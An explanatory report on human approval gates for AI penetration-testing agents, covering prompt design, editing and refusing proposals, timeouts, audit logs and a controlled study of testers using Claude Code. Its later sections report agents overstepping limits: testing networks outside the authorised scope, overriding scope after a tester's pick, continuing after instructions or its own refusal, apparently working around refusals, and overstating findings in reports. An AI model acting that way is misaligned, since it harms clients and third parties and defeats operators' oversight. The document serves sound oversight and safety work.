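Everything on the volunteers' screens was correct, but a real monitor can make mistakes. In a separate test without human reviewers, Hossain and colleagues' monitor flagged 107 of 120 violations, missed seven and classed six as unknown. It also raised five false alarms on 120 legitimate actions. The researchers also let the monitor block actions by itself in runs with two agents, both small open-weight models. Harmful effects fell from 52 to 6 in 120 runs for one agent and from 58 to 7 for the other, and each agent completed four fewer of its 120 legitimate runs. When the records had gaps, the monitor flagged 51 of the 80 violations that depended on earlier steps, down from 69 without gaps.

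Nobody has yet tested whether reviewers notice a false statement on this screen. A confident but false summary could cause the automation bias that the design is supposed to reduce, and Hossain and colleagues say this needs to be studied next. They also describe their analysis as exploratory. Professional testers who rarely see a bad proposal may behave differently from volunteers who saw one every other time.

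The idea still applies quite directly to the retailer's test. If the prompt for the fourth simultaneous scan stated the combined consequence, the operator would see that three scans are already running and that the fourth would bring the total to 200 attempts a second, over the agreed limit. Those numbers would come from the running totals that a platform needs for its rate limits, not from a history of file contents. Activity inside the client's machines is much harder to record, so prompts in this setting will have more unknowns than prompts for an office task.

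### Whether more detail slows people down

One objection to detailed prompts is that operators won't read them, and that they waste the time of those who do. In support of the second point, Hossain and colleagues report that the median decision took about twice as long with CCL as with the short description, and that reviewers found the work considerably more demanding.

How much the extra time matters depends on the number of prompts. In the eight-hour test with 600 proposals, a prompt for each one would take roughly two hours and 45 minutes with short descriptions and five and a half hours with CCL. If only 30 proposals need approval, the extra detail adds about eight minutes over the whole test. Detailed prompts are practical only when the tool asks for approval selectively, and many products aren't built that way. Michael and Roesner (2026) examined five commercial agents in *How Agents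 Ask for Permission* and found that four relied at least partly on frequent prompts. ChatGPT's chat mode showed a prompt for every action that a permission policy covered and offered no way to approve any in advance.

The volunteers apparently read the longer prompts, since their comprehension scores rose with each addition. But their sessions lasted about 20 minutes, too short to show whether anyone would still read the thirtieth prompt of a night shift.

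Detailed descriptions also made people slightly more likely to refuse legitimate work. Suppose one of the 30 proposals is bad and the study's rates apply. With CCL instead of short descriptions, the operator would refuse about four legitimate proposals rather than two or three, but the chance of approving the bad one would fall from 55% to 24%. Refusing a harmless scan usually wastes a few minutes, so the extra refusals are worth accepting in most penetration tests.

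Layout can recover some of the time. CCL presented the same facts as the log, and the median decision with CCL was 5.4 seconds faster, although the interval for that difference extended almost to zero. Another approach is to show supporting material only when the operator asks for it. At some Claude Code prompts, for example, users can press a key for an explanation of the command and its risk. This suits raw tool output and long histories, but it works less well for the target, the rate and the likely harm, because an operator who sees nothing suspicious has no reason to press the key.

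### How the agent can steer the answer

On many platforms, a language model also writes part of the prompt, which may include the wording, the options, their order and the default selection. "Finish mapping the stock system" and "Scan the backup server during its backup" can describe the same scan, but an operator is more likely to approve the first. Such wording can arise without any intent to mislead, because a summary written in terms of the agent's goal tends to make the next step towards that goal sound reasonable.

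The European Data Protection Supervisor's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) warns that a system's output can frame the choices and nudge people towards a conclusion, even when the final decision is theirs. It cites an experiment in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with an AI's suggested classifications. When the suggestion was wrong, their accuracy fell significantly, regardless of experience. A button marked "recommended" in an approval prompt could influence an operator in a similar way, although the experiment did not test the approval of actions.

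People also tend to keep a preselected answer (default bias) and to favour the option they see first (primacy bias). jorgeraad, an engineer at a company that makes an offensive security agent, relied on these findings to propose advisory practice HO-A02 for APTS. The proposal gives no measurements from approval prompts in penetration testing, so the size of either effect there is unknown. It does identify a real gap in the audit trail, because a log can record "operator approved" without showing that the prompt highlighted approval and made refusal hard to see.

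HO-A02 has four measures, in rising order of cost:

1. Record whether the operator actively chose an answer or just clicked through the default.
2. Log which model, with which instructions, shaped what the operator saw.
3. Record every option that the system considered, including any it removed before showing the prompt.
4. For high-impact actions, preselect nothing and make refusal as prominent as approval. Consider a random order of options and, for the most severe actions, have the operator type a confirmation.

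Recording click-throughs takes little effort and could be very informative. If the operator accepted the default in 28 of 30 approvals, the client has a reason to ask how much review took place. The record of removed options would show whether the agent considered waiting until 03:00 but didn't offer that option. These logs help later investigators, but only the fourth measure changes what the operator sees. With random order, an operator who has learned where the refusal button is may press the wrong button in a hurry.

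The options a prompt offers can matter as much as their order. In the Codex prompt that Zhong and colleagues reproduce, one answer approves the edit and also tells the agent not to ask again about that editing command. A user who picks it to get past one harmless change gives the agent lasting permission to use that command, perhaps without meaning to.

OWASP merged HO-A02 into the standard's appendix on 1 May 2026 and marked it as a candidate for promotion in version 0.2.0. That version had not appeared by November, so the practice was still advisory. OWASP doesn't count advisory practices towards any tier, so a platform can conform fully to APTS while preselecting "approve" on every prompt.

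### Two prompts for one scan

At 02:00, the agent proposes to scan the retailer's backup server. A poor prompt might look like this:

> Continue mapping the stock system?
>
> scan --targets next.txt --profile standard
>
> [Approve (recommended)]  Skip

The operator can't see the target, the rate or the reason, and pressing Enter starts the scan. A better prompt for the same action would be:

> Scan 192.0.2.90 to list its services. 50 connection attempts a second, from 02:00 to about 02:10.
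>
> Scope: in the agreed range and hours. No other scan is running.
>
> Possible effect: may slow tonight's backup or make it fail. This is a prediction.
>
> Undo: the scan changes no files, but stopping it won't repair a failed backup.
>
> Evidence: a page on 192.0.2.80 names this as the backup server. Another page there gives 02:00 as the backup time. Neither is confirmed by the client. [Open both pages]
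>
> [Refuse]  [Run at 03:00]  [Run now, once]

The platform can fill in the scope, rate and time from its own records. The possible effect is harder to fill in, because a person or model must connect the scan with the backup. Without the retailer's backup schedule, a model has to infer the connection from pages on the client's servers, and those pages may be out of date or misleading. The prompt therefore names the pages and marks them as unconfirmed. If the operator approves, the platform must execute only the exact action that was approved.

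## Editing, redirecting and rejecting a proposal

The better prompt for the backup server lets the approver refuse the scan, run it at 03:00, or run it once now. Products differ in the choices they offer. Seqera's *Command approval*, the documentation for a general command-line assistant, shows a prompt with keys for approving a command, rejecting it or editing it before it runs. ai-tool-guard's *Approval Workflows* describes a software library for building approval gates into an agent. The approver can allow an action, deny it with an optional reason, or allow it with changed settings. In the documentation's example, an agent asks to delete every record in a database, and the approver limits the deletion to 100 records marked as tests.

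An Internet-Draft by Sato, one person's proposal and not an internet standard, lists the options approve, approve with constraints, redirect, terminate and defer. It does not include a plain "reject".

These answers differ in what runs and in what the agent needs to be told afterwards. The last column lists the information we recommend sending to the agent, though products vary in how much of it they send.

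| Decision | What runs | What the agent should receive |
|---|---|---|
| Approve | The exact proposal, once | The result |
| Approve with changed parameters | The operator's version | The result and a list of the changes |
| Choose another option | The alternative, such as the same scan at 03:00 | The choice, then the result |
| Reject | Nothing | Notice that the operator refused |
| Reject with a reason | Nothing | The refusal, the reason and what else it rules out |
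| Approve a class of actions | This proposal and later ones that match | The result and the limits of the permission |

Redirecting is less precise than editing because the model has to interpret the operator's instruction, which it doesn't have to do with an edit. The model then writes a new proposal, which needs its own check. In pentest-ai, a penetration-testing tool, the operator presses Ctrl+C twice within 600 milliseconds to pause the run, and can then skip a step, resume, abort or inject an instruction.

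Some people want to respond to a proposed action in a way that few approval prompts offer. When an agent asks to delete a file, one software practitioner interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* asks it why. If the reason is good, the practitioner prefers to delete the file by hand.

APTS has separate requirements for setting parameters and changing them. AL-003, "Parameter Configuration by Human Operator", is mandatory from Tier 1 and fits level L1, where the human chooses everything in advance. AL-009, "Tool-Proposed Actions with Operator Modification Capability", appears at Tier 2. OWASP classes it as a "should", not a "must", so a platform that only lets operators approve or reject proposals can still conform.

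Parameters set in advance can also be vague. CodeWall's three depth settings, Light, Standard and Thorough, are quick to choose, but users can't check "Light" against an agreed limit of 50 attempts a second.

### Approving a class of actions

An approval can cover future actions by type, by time or both. Copilot CLI and Codex, two coding agents, distinguish one-time approval from approval that lasts a session or longer, according to *Let the Agent Do It?*. Trend Micro, a security company, has customers choose how long an approval for remote shell access (typing commands on a distant machine) stays valid.

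Seqera's assistant has three approval modes, which set the classes of command it can run without a prompt. The strictest allows only commands that read information. The most permissive allows everything except 13 listed commands, such as those that delete files or shut down the computer. Every entry on that list concerns the user's own machine, so a scan of someone else's network would run without a prompt unless it needed administrator rights. Seqera didn't design the assistant for penetration testing, and its list would give a tester almost no protection against overreach.

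APTS requires "Pre-Approved Action Categories and Decision Trees" (AL-015) from Tier 2. The categories are difficult to define narrowly enough. One interviewee in *Let the Agent Do It?* asked a coding agent to change a single project but gave it access to the whole workspace, and the agent changed other projects too, as its permissions allowed. Similarly, an operator in a penetration test might want one server scanned but approve scans of the whole authorised range.

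A platform shouldn't create such a permission automatically just because an operator has approved 20 similar scans. The same researchers warn against treating repeated approval as a stable preference, since their participants clicked through familiar prompts when tired or short of time.

### An edit, step by step

Suppose another client, a logistics company, has authorised tests of 10.20.4.0/24. The /24 means that the first 24 of the address's 32 bits are fixed. The other 8 can take any value, so the range contains 2^8, or 256, addresses. The agent finds a page that describes the company's internal network and proposes scanning 10.20.0.0/16 at 500 attempts a second. That range leaves 16 bits free, so it contains 65,536 addresses.

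The platform can't let anyone approve that, because 65,280 of the addresses are out of scope. But the idea is partly sound, so the prompt can offer editing and rejection without an approve button. The operator decides to start with 10.20.4.0/28, which is 16 addresses, at 20 attempts a second. The edit should then go through these steps:

1. Freeze the proposal. The platform stores an exact copy that the agent can't alter. Otherwise the agent might revise the action while the operator is reading, and the edit would apply to something the operator hasn't seen.
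2. Change the fields. The operator enters the new range and rate. If the operator writes "scan fewer addresses, more slowly" instead, the agent must draft a new proposal, which may differ in other ways.
3. Check scope and risk again. Without this check, a typing error runs with a human approval attached.
4. Record both versions. If the platform keeps only the final one, the log shows a cautious scan of 16 addresses and no sign that the agent wanted 65,536.
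5. Execute the stored version. If the agent retypes the command, it may run its original proposal.
6. Tell the agent what changed. Otherwise it may treat results from 16 addresses as results for the whole network.

ai-tool-guard freezes a proposal by copying its settings and computing a hash, a short fingerprint that changes if the data changes. The hash detects tampering with the settings, but if the target is a file such as "hosts.txt", it covers only the file's name. The platform therefore has to fill in the addresses before the hash is computed. After an edit, the platform needs a new hash for the version that will run, because the first one covers only the original proposal.

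In ai-tool-guard, changing one setting can remove others, because the tool merges the approver's changes into the original settings only at the top level. Suppose a proposal has a group of settings called "limits", containing a rate of 500 and a finishing time of 04:00. If the approver replaces "limits" with a group containing only a rate of 20, the finishing time disappears. The approver has slowed the scan down but accidentally allowed it to run into the working day. Showing the complete edited action before it runs would expose the mistake, but it would give the approver another screen to read.

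According to its documentation, the library merges the changes and then returns the final settings without a second policy check. A developer who wants one has to add it.

### A slip from /28 to /18

The second check matters most when the operator makes a typing error. For example, entering 10.20.4.0/18 instead of 10.20.4.0/28 selects 16,384 addresses, from 10.20.0.0 to 10.20.63.255, of which only 256 are authorised.

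A check of only the address that the operator typed, 10.20.4.0, would miss this because that address is inside the authorised range. A rule that edits may only narrow a proposal would also miss it, because a /18 is a quarter of the /16 that the agent asked for, even though it's 64 times the size of the authorised range. The platform has to confirm that every address in the edited range is authorised. For a single authorised block, the edited range must be no larger than the block and must start with the same fixed bits. If the scope consists of several blocks with exclusions, the platform has to compare the edited range with every block and exclusion.

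The lower rate would not make the error harmless. If the scanner makes 1,000 attempts on each address and works upwards from the lowest, it would first go through the 1,024 addresses below 10.20.4.0. At 20 attempts a second, it would spend more than 14 hours on unauthorised addresses before reaching the first permitted one. The intended scan of 16 addresses would take about 13 minutes.

An edit that fixes one problem can break another limit. Slowing a scan of all 256 authorised addresses from 500 attempts a second to 20 would increase its duration from under nine minutes to about three hours and 33 minutes, so a scan that started at 01:00 would run past a 04:00 deadline. The second check must therefore cover the hours as well as the addresses. An edit can also change who can approve the action, for example by adding a server for which the authority matrix requires the client's approval.

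OWASP's APTS covers the scope part of this in SE-006, "Pre-Action Scope Validation", which is mandatory from Tier 1. A platform that applies it immediately before execution will catch the /18 no matter who typed it. APTS also requires limits on rate, bandwidth and payload from the same tier (SC-004).

Once the scan has finished, the agent could receive this note with the output:

> The operator changed this scan's target from 10.20.0.0/16 to 10.20.4.0/28 and its rate from 500 attempts a second to 20. The client has authorised only 10.20.4.0/24, so do not propose targets outside that range. The scan did not test the other 240 addresses in it.

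If the note is missing, the agent might conclude that the scan failed and propose the /16 again, or that the network contains only the few machines it found. The second error is worse for the client, who could read in the final report that the tester examined the whole network when the scan covered only 16 addresses.

### What a refusal rules out

When an operator rejects an action, the agent usually looks for another way to finish its task. This is often what the operator wants. For example, an operator who rejects a fast scan may accept a slower one. But the agent can also find another way to reach the result the operator meant to prevent.

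One interviewee in *Let the Agent Do It?* was debugging software with Codex in a mode that was supposed to ask for permission, and refused several requests. Eventually the agent stopped asking but kept working. The interviewee believed it had worked around the refusals and couldn't tell whether its new approach respected the limits. This is one person's recollection, with no log to confirm it, but it shows that refusing one action can leave unclear whether the agent may pursue the same result another way. The researchers recommend distinguishing "you may not read my passwords file" from a ban on anything that needs the password.

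An operator's refusal can bar a method, a target or a goal. For example, refusing a scan of the retailer's backup server, 192.0.2.90, could rule out the scan, the server or the goal the scan was meant to serve.

| What the refusal bars | Instruction to the agent | What it may still do | How the platform can enforce it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Method | Do not scan 192.0.2.90 before 03:00 | Read what it has already collected about the server | A fixed rule on tool, address and time |
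| Target | Leave 192.0.2.90 alone tonight | Scan other authorised servers | Remove the address from tonight's scope |
| Goal | Do not map the stock system | Work on the web shop | Only partly, because someone has to judge what each later action is for |

Without one of these instructions, the agent might connect to the backup server's services one at a time, or look on a neighbouring server for details of how the stock system is arranged. Connecting to the services would still put load on a server that is making a backup, but looking on the neighbouring server would not, and would be acceptable unless the operator had barred the goal.

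The platform should store bans on methods and targets as rules outside the model, because a written ban can get lost from the agent's record in a long session, as one of Yu and colleagues' respondents explained. A ban on a goal is harder to turn into a rule. The platform can list the stock system's addresses, but it may not know all of them, and pages about the system could be anywhere. If a goal is off limits, the operator should probably also ban the known targets and require approval for anything new that turns up.

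A reason for rejecting a proposal helps only if the agent can use it. ai-tool-guard makes the reason optional, and one of its examples is "Request rejected by the on-call operator," which doesn't specify whether the rate, the time or the server was the problem. Approval prompts could offer a few buttons, such as "too fast", "not this server" and "stop pursuing this", with room for a note. Choosing one would take a second or two longer than a bare refusal and could avoid several later prompts.

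Refusals should also have an end date. A ban on scanning before 03:00 expires by itself, but an operator who bans testing on a server because it looks fragile may forget to lift the ban, leaving an unexplained gap in the client's report.

### When nobody answers

Requirement HO-003, on timeouts and safe defaults, applies from Tier 1. If the time limit passes without approval, the proposal doesn't run. Elastic's *From recommendation to remediation in 4 stages*, a guide to approval gates for fixing faults in computer systems, likewise advises designers never to treat silence as approval.

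Products differ in how they limit the time for review. Elastic's pause step has no time limit unless the designer adds one. The guide's example sets a 30-minute limit on the entire workflow, so any time spent gathering evidence leaves less for the reviewer. ai-tool-guard allows five minutes by default, checks the elapsed time when the answer arrives, and treats a late approval as a refusal.

Short time limits on approval can discourage editing. Under a five-minute limit, an operator who opens the prompt after three minutes and spends another three correcting the range would lose the edit, but could have approved the original proposal in time on opening the prompt. The platform could extend the limit while the operator is editing, provided that it rechecks the permitted testing hours and the state of the target before running anything.

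The agent should be able to tell a timeout from a refusal. It should respect a refusal, but after a timeout it may reasonably ask again when an operator is available. In ai-tool-guard's example for the messaging service Slack, both outcomes reach the software as "not approved", and only the text of the reason identifies the timeout. If the agent asks again after every timeout, an operator who returns from a break will find a queue of identical prompts.

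Sato's draft has a separate provision for read-only operations while the agent waits for a decision. A penetration-testing platform can't exempt all of them from approval, because they would include scans. It could let the agent analyse output it has already collected, which involves no contact with the target.

Doing nothing when a proposal goes unanswered is usually safe, but it can leave cleanup undone. Suppose the agent created a test account on one of the retailer's servers and asks at 03:55 for permission to remove it. If nobody answers, the account will still be there when the test ends. The operator can avoid this by approving the removal at the same time as the creation, so that the agent can remove the account without waiting for an answer.

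### The record of a decision

HO-005 requires a chain of custody for delegated authority and an audit trail of decisions. It applies only from Tier 2, so a Tier 1 platform does not have to keep the audit trail.

Elastic recommends tying five things together in one record: the evidence, the exact action, the person who decided, the deadline and what actually ran. An edit adds the original proposal and every attempted change. For the logistics company, the record might read:

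At 01:12:05, the agent proposes scanning 10.20.0.0/16 at 500 attempts a second, citing an internal network page as evidence. The scope check finds 65,280 addresses out of scope, and a decision is due by 01:27:05. At 01:13:40, Operator A changes the target to 10.20.4.0/18 and the rate to 20 attempts a second. The scope check still finds 16,128 addresses out of scope, so the scan is blocked. At 01:14:02, Operator A changes the target to 10.20.4.0/28, and the proposal passes the scope, rate and hours checks. The scan starts at 01:14:03 and ends at 01:27:23, and the platform then sends the agent the results and both changes.

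The record should include the blocked attempt even though nothing ran. If operators often mistype ranges, the company can replace the text box with a list of authorised ranges. The record should also include refusals. Elastic's example keeps the same evidence for a declined action as for an approved one, and adds the reviewer's notes and a statement that no action ran.

The approval record should take the approver's identity from the operator's login. ai-tool-guard's command-line example instead prompts the approver to type a name and records whatever they enter. One of Elastic's sample messages begins "Approved by" but then fills in the reviewer's notes rather than their name. The record should also show what the operator was offered and whether an answer was preselected, as advisory practice HO-A02 proposes.

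To make later changes visible, APTS requires hash chains from Tier 1 (AR-012). Each entry carries a hash computed from its own contents and from the hash before it:

h(i) = H(h(i−1), entry i)

Altering the 01:13:40 entry changes its hash and every hash after it. This exposes the alteration only if an earlier copy of the hashes exists somewhere else, because a person who controls the whole log could recompute the chain. OWASP requires the audit trail to be isolated from the agent's own environment, but only at Tier 2 and above.

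### What the power to edit does to people

Editing helps when an operator corrects a wrong range, but it could also make people more willing to accept a proposal they should reject. Most of the relevant research is about forecasts rather than approvals.

*Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2018) studied people who could choose between their own forecasts and those of a statistical model. The participants knew that the model made mistakes, and they earned more for accurate forecasts. In the first of three experiments, they predicted students' scores on a standardised test. About a third chose the model when they had to accept its forecasts unchanged, compared with about three-quarters when they could adjust each forecast by up to 10 percentile points.

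The amount of control people had over the forecasts hardly affected whether they chose the model. In the second experiment, about as many people chose it when they could change its forecasts by up to two points as when they could change them by up to 10. In the third, people who could modify the forecasts were more satisfied with the process and more likely to think the model was better than they were. Those who could make changes also forecast more accurately, mainly because more of them relied on the model, which was more accurate than they were.

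Cheng and Chouldechova (2023) repeated part of this work with participants from two online recruitment services. They partly confirmed that people accept a model more readily when they can adjust it, but they had difficulty reproducing the effect, so its size is uncertain. They also let some participants influence how the model was built. Choosing the type of algorithm made people more willing to use the model, but choosing the information that went into it did not.

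Company forecasts provide better evidence on whether people's changes are any good. In *Effective Forecasting and Judgmental Adjustments*, Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues (2009) examined more than 60,000 forecasts from four supply-chain companies, where planners adjusted figures produced by software. In three of the companies, the adjustments improved accuracy on average. Large adjustments tended to help most, while small ones often made the forecast worse. A plausible explanation is that people make large changes when they have information the software lacks, such as a coming promotion, and small ones when they merely feel they should do something.

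The same distinction seems useful for approval prompts. Narrowing a /16 to the authorised range uses a fact about the client's agreement, but slowing a scan during the 02:00 backup from 50 attempts a second to 25 may only feel cautious. The slower scan would put less load on the server but take twice as long, so it could overlap with more of the backup. The operator may then think they have dealt with the risk, when it would have been better to wait until 03:00.

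In the forecasting experiments, the model forecast better than the people did, so anything that made them accept its forecasts more often improved the results. An approval gate, however, exists to catch the agent's wrong proposals, and editing does harm if it makes operators accept more of those too. Dietvorst and colleagues' finding about small adjustments is a warning, because a prompt that let operators change the rate but not the target might make them feel in control without giving them the control they need.

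Elastic is wary of editing for another reason. It thinks a proposal isn't specific enough if the reviewer has to fill in hosts and settings, so its guide recommends a form with one required decision and optional notes. That works for clearing a cache on one known machine, but in a penetration test the operator may know that a server is fragile when the agent can't find out. A yes-or-no prompt would then force the operator to reject the proposal and wait for another, though it would also prevent the slip to /18.

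A direct test of whether an edit option improves decisions would give one group of operators a prompt with only approve and reject, and another group the same prompt with an edit option added. Both groups would review seeded proposals, which are harmless test items made to look like bad proposals. Some would need only a narrower range or a later start, while the rest should be refused whatever their settings. If editing improves decisions, the group that can edit should fix more of the fixable proposals and refuse just as many of the others. If it mainly makes people readier to accept, that group will edit and approve proposals it should refuse, for example by changing the rate on a scan that should never run.

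## How testers intervened in a controlled penetration test

Besides their survey, Yu and colleagues ran an experiment in which only half the testers had an agent. They recorded what the assisted testers told the agent over a full working day. The experiment shows how often people steer, stop or approve an agent that is attacking a network, and how often the testing leaves the authorised scope while they do so. It doesn't compare different kinds of approval prompt.

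Yu and colleagues recruited 40 people with penetration-testing experience and matched them in 20 pairs, mainly on that experience and partly on their experience with language models. One member of each pair, chosen at random, used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, running on the language model DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. The other could not use a language model. Everyone had eight hours, the same authorised scope and their own copy of the same network. The researchers also ran the same agent once without a human, in the same network and with the same scope and testing budget.

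The network had four zones, and testers could reach only the outermost from outside. They had to break into a machine there to reach the office, operations and core networks, which were behind a firewall. They started with one address and a statement of the scope, and had to discover everything else. They therefore found most of their possible targets partway through the test, when it is easiest to make a mistake about scope.

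### Gains from having the agent

| | With the agent (20 people) | Without it (20 people) | Agent alone (one run) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean score | 65.95 | 26.75 | 76 |
| Mean number of findings | 15.3 | 5.6 | 22 |
| Found a weakness on an internal machine | 13 of 20 | 3 of 20 | No |
| Tested something out of scope | 15 of 20 | 2 of 20 | Yes |
| Out-of-scope attempts, in total | 505 | 8 | 73 |

Two security experts gave each confirmed weakness between one and eight points for severity, with a third to settle disagreements. A tester's score is the sum of those points. The assisted tester scored higher in 18 of the 20 pairs, but the highest score, 158, went to someone working without the agent. The best assisted tester scored 135. The unassisted testers also found 16 weaknesses that no assisted tester found, and the experts rated 11 of those high or critical.

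The agent alone scored more than the average assisted tester but found nothing beyond the outer zone. Yu and colleagues take this as a sign that people and agents get further together than either does separately. The comparison with unassisted people is solid, but the comparison with the agent alone is based on a single run. Seven of the 20 assisted testers also found nothing on an internal machine, so if the agent alone had the same chance of getting in as an assisted tester, a single run would still fail 35% of the time.

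The assisted testers' additional findings also required more checking. The experts rejected about a quarter of the 411 candidate findings that assisted testers submitted and about a fifth of the 139 from unassisted testers. One assisted tester reported that some passwords came from the machine at 10.11.36.5, when the evidence showed that they came from 10.11.36.99, so a client who relied on the report would have repaired the wrong machine.

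### Testing outside the scope

Yu and colleagues counted each operation against an unauthorised host as one attempt. They also counted each scan of an unauthorised subnet (a block of addresses) as one attempt, even if it covered every address in a single round, so the 505 attempts may have touched far more than 505 machines.

Four people made 87.1% of those attempts, between 85 and 133 each. The other 11 who overreached made between one and 11. The total is about 63 times that of the unassisted testers, mostly because of those four people. The difference in how many people overreached remains when the researchers leave out those four and their partners, with 11 of 16 assisted testers overreaching against 2 of 16 unassisted ones. The p-value they report for the full comparison, 0.00098, corresponds to 14 pairs in which only the assisted tester overreached and one in which only the unassisted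 tester did.

Because the agent was assigned at random, this is good evidence that having it caused more overreach, at least with this model on this network, though the experiment doesn't show how. An agent carries out more actions in eight hours than a person can, so it has more opportunities to go wrong. It also got more testers into the internal zones, from which they could reach further networks. But access to those zones can't be the whole explanation, since the agent working alone made 73 out-of-scope attempts without a single internal finding.

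Measurement may account for a little of the difference. The researchers had the agent's logs for the assisted testers but only screen recordings for the others, and a person watching hours of video can miss a mistyped address. They would have had to miss this mistake in about a dozen testers' recordings to remove the difference, which seems unlikely. Both groups worked on an isolated practice network where they couldn't harm a real third party, so some testers may have cared less about the boundary than they would with a client.

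All 15 of these assisted testers were present throughout and could intervene. Four of them had more out-of-scope attempts than the agent made by itself.

### What the testers told the agent

All 20 assisted testers began by giving the agent the whole task, with its goals and scope. In the survey, people who work this way complained most about scope and safety boundaries. After handing over the task, the testers intervened 1,131 times in total. Each intervened between 8 and 182 times, with a median of 44, or roughly once every 11 minutes.

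Two experts sorted the interventions into six types and recorded what the agent did next. A message such as "leave that server and try the other subnet, slowly" can belong to more than one type, so the shares below add up to more than 100%.

| Type | What the tester did | Interventions | Followed by a change of path |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steer | Chose or changed a target, method, priority or next step | 544 (48.1%) | 44.7% |
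| Constrain | Set a limit, or interrupted or ended an action | 243 (21.5%) | 45.7% |
| Inform | Supplied an observation, result or other fact | 196 (17.3%) | 26.0% |
| Approve | Accepted a proposal or let work continue | 193 (17.1%) | 16.1% |
| Check | Asked for a status, an explanation or verification | 146 (12.9%) | 18.5% |
| Correct | Pointed out an error | 40 (3.5%) | 20.0% |

Testers' messages differed considerably depending on who had started the exchange. In the 614 cases where the agent had paused for a reply, testers approved something 26.7% of the time and constrained the agent 6.7% of the time. In the 517 cases where testers spoke up without being asked, they approved something 5.6% of the time and constrained the agent 39.1% of the time. About 202 of the 243 constraints came from these unprompted interruptions.

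The agent chose when to pause, and in the exchanges that Yu and colleagues reviewed, it paused to report machines it had found, describe an obstacle or offer possible next steps. Testers would face different questions at a gate that stopped only risky proposals, and might well refuse more often. Not every constraint was about safety, either. One tester stopped a slow attack because it was using up the eight hours. The numbers therefore don't quite support the conclusion that asking people for approval mostly produces approval and that real control comes from interruption. Still, if these testers had been able to speak only when the agent asked, they would have had no chance to impose most of their constraints.

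When the agent paused, testers steered it in 53.3% of replies, about twice as often as they approved, and 17 of the 20 testers steered more often than they approved. They picked the next target, named a method, or sent the agent back to something it had given up on. Testers could not have given most of these instructions through a prompt that offered only "approve" and "reject".

Testers intervened most often in the post-exploitation phase, which accounted for 30.6% of interventions. Constraints made up 29.2% of the interventions in that phase, compared with 21.5% overall. Another 18.5% of all interventions came while the agent was organising results and writing the report. For example, one tester told the agent to state that it had not completed an attack that its draft might otherwise have overstated. Another tester with the same finding let the agent call it an account takeover, although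 nobody had taken over an account.

### Whether "approve" meant approving a command

The study labels a tester's statement "approve" if it accepts a proposed action or plan or lets existing work continue, so "yes, carry on" counts. The number of these labels is not the number of decisions made at an approval gate.

In Manual mode, Claude Code prompts the user for approval before most actions that edit files, run commands or reach the network, according to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*. Other modes remove some or all of these prompts. Yu and colleagues don't say in their paper or its appendices which mode their testers used.

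With its default settings, Claude Code would most likely have prompted the testers for approval before most commands. The experiment used version 2.1.278, and Anthropic's *Permission modes* explains that before version 2.1.283, sessions started in auto mode only on certain subscription plans. In auto mode, a second model reviews actions in place of the user. Claude Code also falls back to Manual when the model doesn't support auto mode, and a DeepSeek model probably doesn't.

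The counts, however, suggest that the agents did not stop for approval before most commands. The 193 approvals average fewer than ten per tester over eight hours, while the agents' logs contain 106,593 records. An agent that stopped before most commands should have produced far more than ten prompts in that time. The researchers or testers may have switched the prompts off or approved whole classes of command in advance. Or the prompts may have been on and the coders left them out, since the coding scheme covers only "substantive" interventions and a keypress on a permission prompt may not have qualified.

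The published paper does not make clear whether the approval prompts were on, so it is unclear whether the overreach figures are evidence about approval gates. If the prompts were on, 15 of 20 people overreached despite them, which would be a serious failure of command-by-command approval. If they were off, the experiment has no bearing on such prompts.

### Changes of path after an intervention

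For each intervention, the coders compared what the agent was doing beforehand with what it did afterward, up to the next intervention. The agent stayed on the same path in 65.3% of cases, switched to another in 31.0%, and added a new direction while keeping the old one in 3.6%. Either kind of change followed 44.5% of the interventions that steered or constrained the agent and 16.1% of those that did neither. This difference appeared for all 20 testers, and it appeared both when the agent had asked for input and when it had not.

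The association between what testers said and whether the agent changed path doesn't show that one caused the other. Testers were randomly assigned to work with or without an agent, but those who had one chose what to say to it and when. People tend to approve when things are going well and constrain when they are going badly, and an agent in trouble might have changed course anyway. Part of the association also comes from the definitions, because steering includes naming a new target, and moving to a new target counts as a change of path. To measure the effect of a constraint, researchers would have to randomise when testers impose one.

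Perhaps more surprisingly, the agent continued what it was doing after over half of the steering and constraining interventions. This can happen even when the agent follows its tester's instructions. The coders counted a pause as continuing if the agent kept its place, so they would code a scan that a tester halted during a backup and let resume an hour later as "continue". They also counted telling the agent to press on with the current target as steering.

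A few cases show how much redirecting the agent could help. One tester saw the agent stall on a web application and sent it to a different one, through which it later reached the internal network. The agent running alone stayed on the first application, collected its 22 findings and never reached the internal network. In two other runs, the agent reported that it had no promising options left. One tester told it to look more widely, and it broke into internal machines. The other accepted the assessment and ended the test, so it is unknown whether that agent would have found a way in.

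Testers who intervened more also scored higher (a rank correlation of 0.70 across the 20 testers), but an agent that makes progress gives its tester more to respond to, so the progress may explain the interventions. Two testers' agents each processed about 500 million tokens, the chunks of text in which a model reads and writes. One of these testers intervened 14 times and scored 12, and the other intervened 83 times and scored 135. A third tester intervened only 27 times and scored 126, though that tester's agent processed about three times as many tokens.

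### A choice that the agent treated as authorisation

In one run, the agent listed possible directions for the test, including a network outside the authorised scope. The tester selected that network, and the agent treated the selection as authorisation and began testing. It later recognised that the network was not in the original scope, but continued because the tester had approved it.

A tester who picks from a list reasonably assumes that everything on it is allowed, and the agent that offered the list reasonably acts on the choice. Together, though, they tested a network that neither was authorized to test. The tester's selection also did more damage than a single bad approval would, because the agent later used it to override a scope statement it could still read. An approval record for this run would show that a human chose the network, and an investigator might take that as evidence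 of oversight.

A scope check on each option, run before the tester saw the list, would have kept this network off it.

In another run, the agent again identified targets outside the scope and proposed testing them. This tester explicitly prohibited it, and the agent did not carry out the proposed actions. That prohibition was a response to specific proposals, and broader instructions were less effective. One tester restricted the agent to authorised networks, but it started out-of-scope testing anyway. Another asked it to check the connection to two permitted subnets, and it discovered a third, which was off limits, and tested that too without asking. In a further run, the agent itself refused to test networks outside the documented scope, but later did so.

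These runs are too few to establish that specific prohibitions work and general ones don't. Yu and colleagues also don't report how many of the 505 attempts followed a tester's choice and how many the agent began unasked. If most were never presented to a person, better prompts would have prevented few of them. The researchers conclude that the system should enforce the limits through controls on tool calls and network access.

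### Checking commands in a hacking contest

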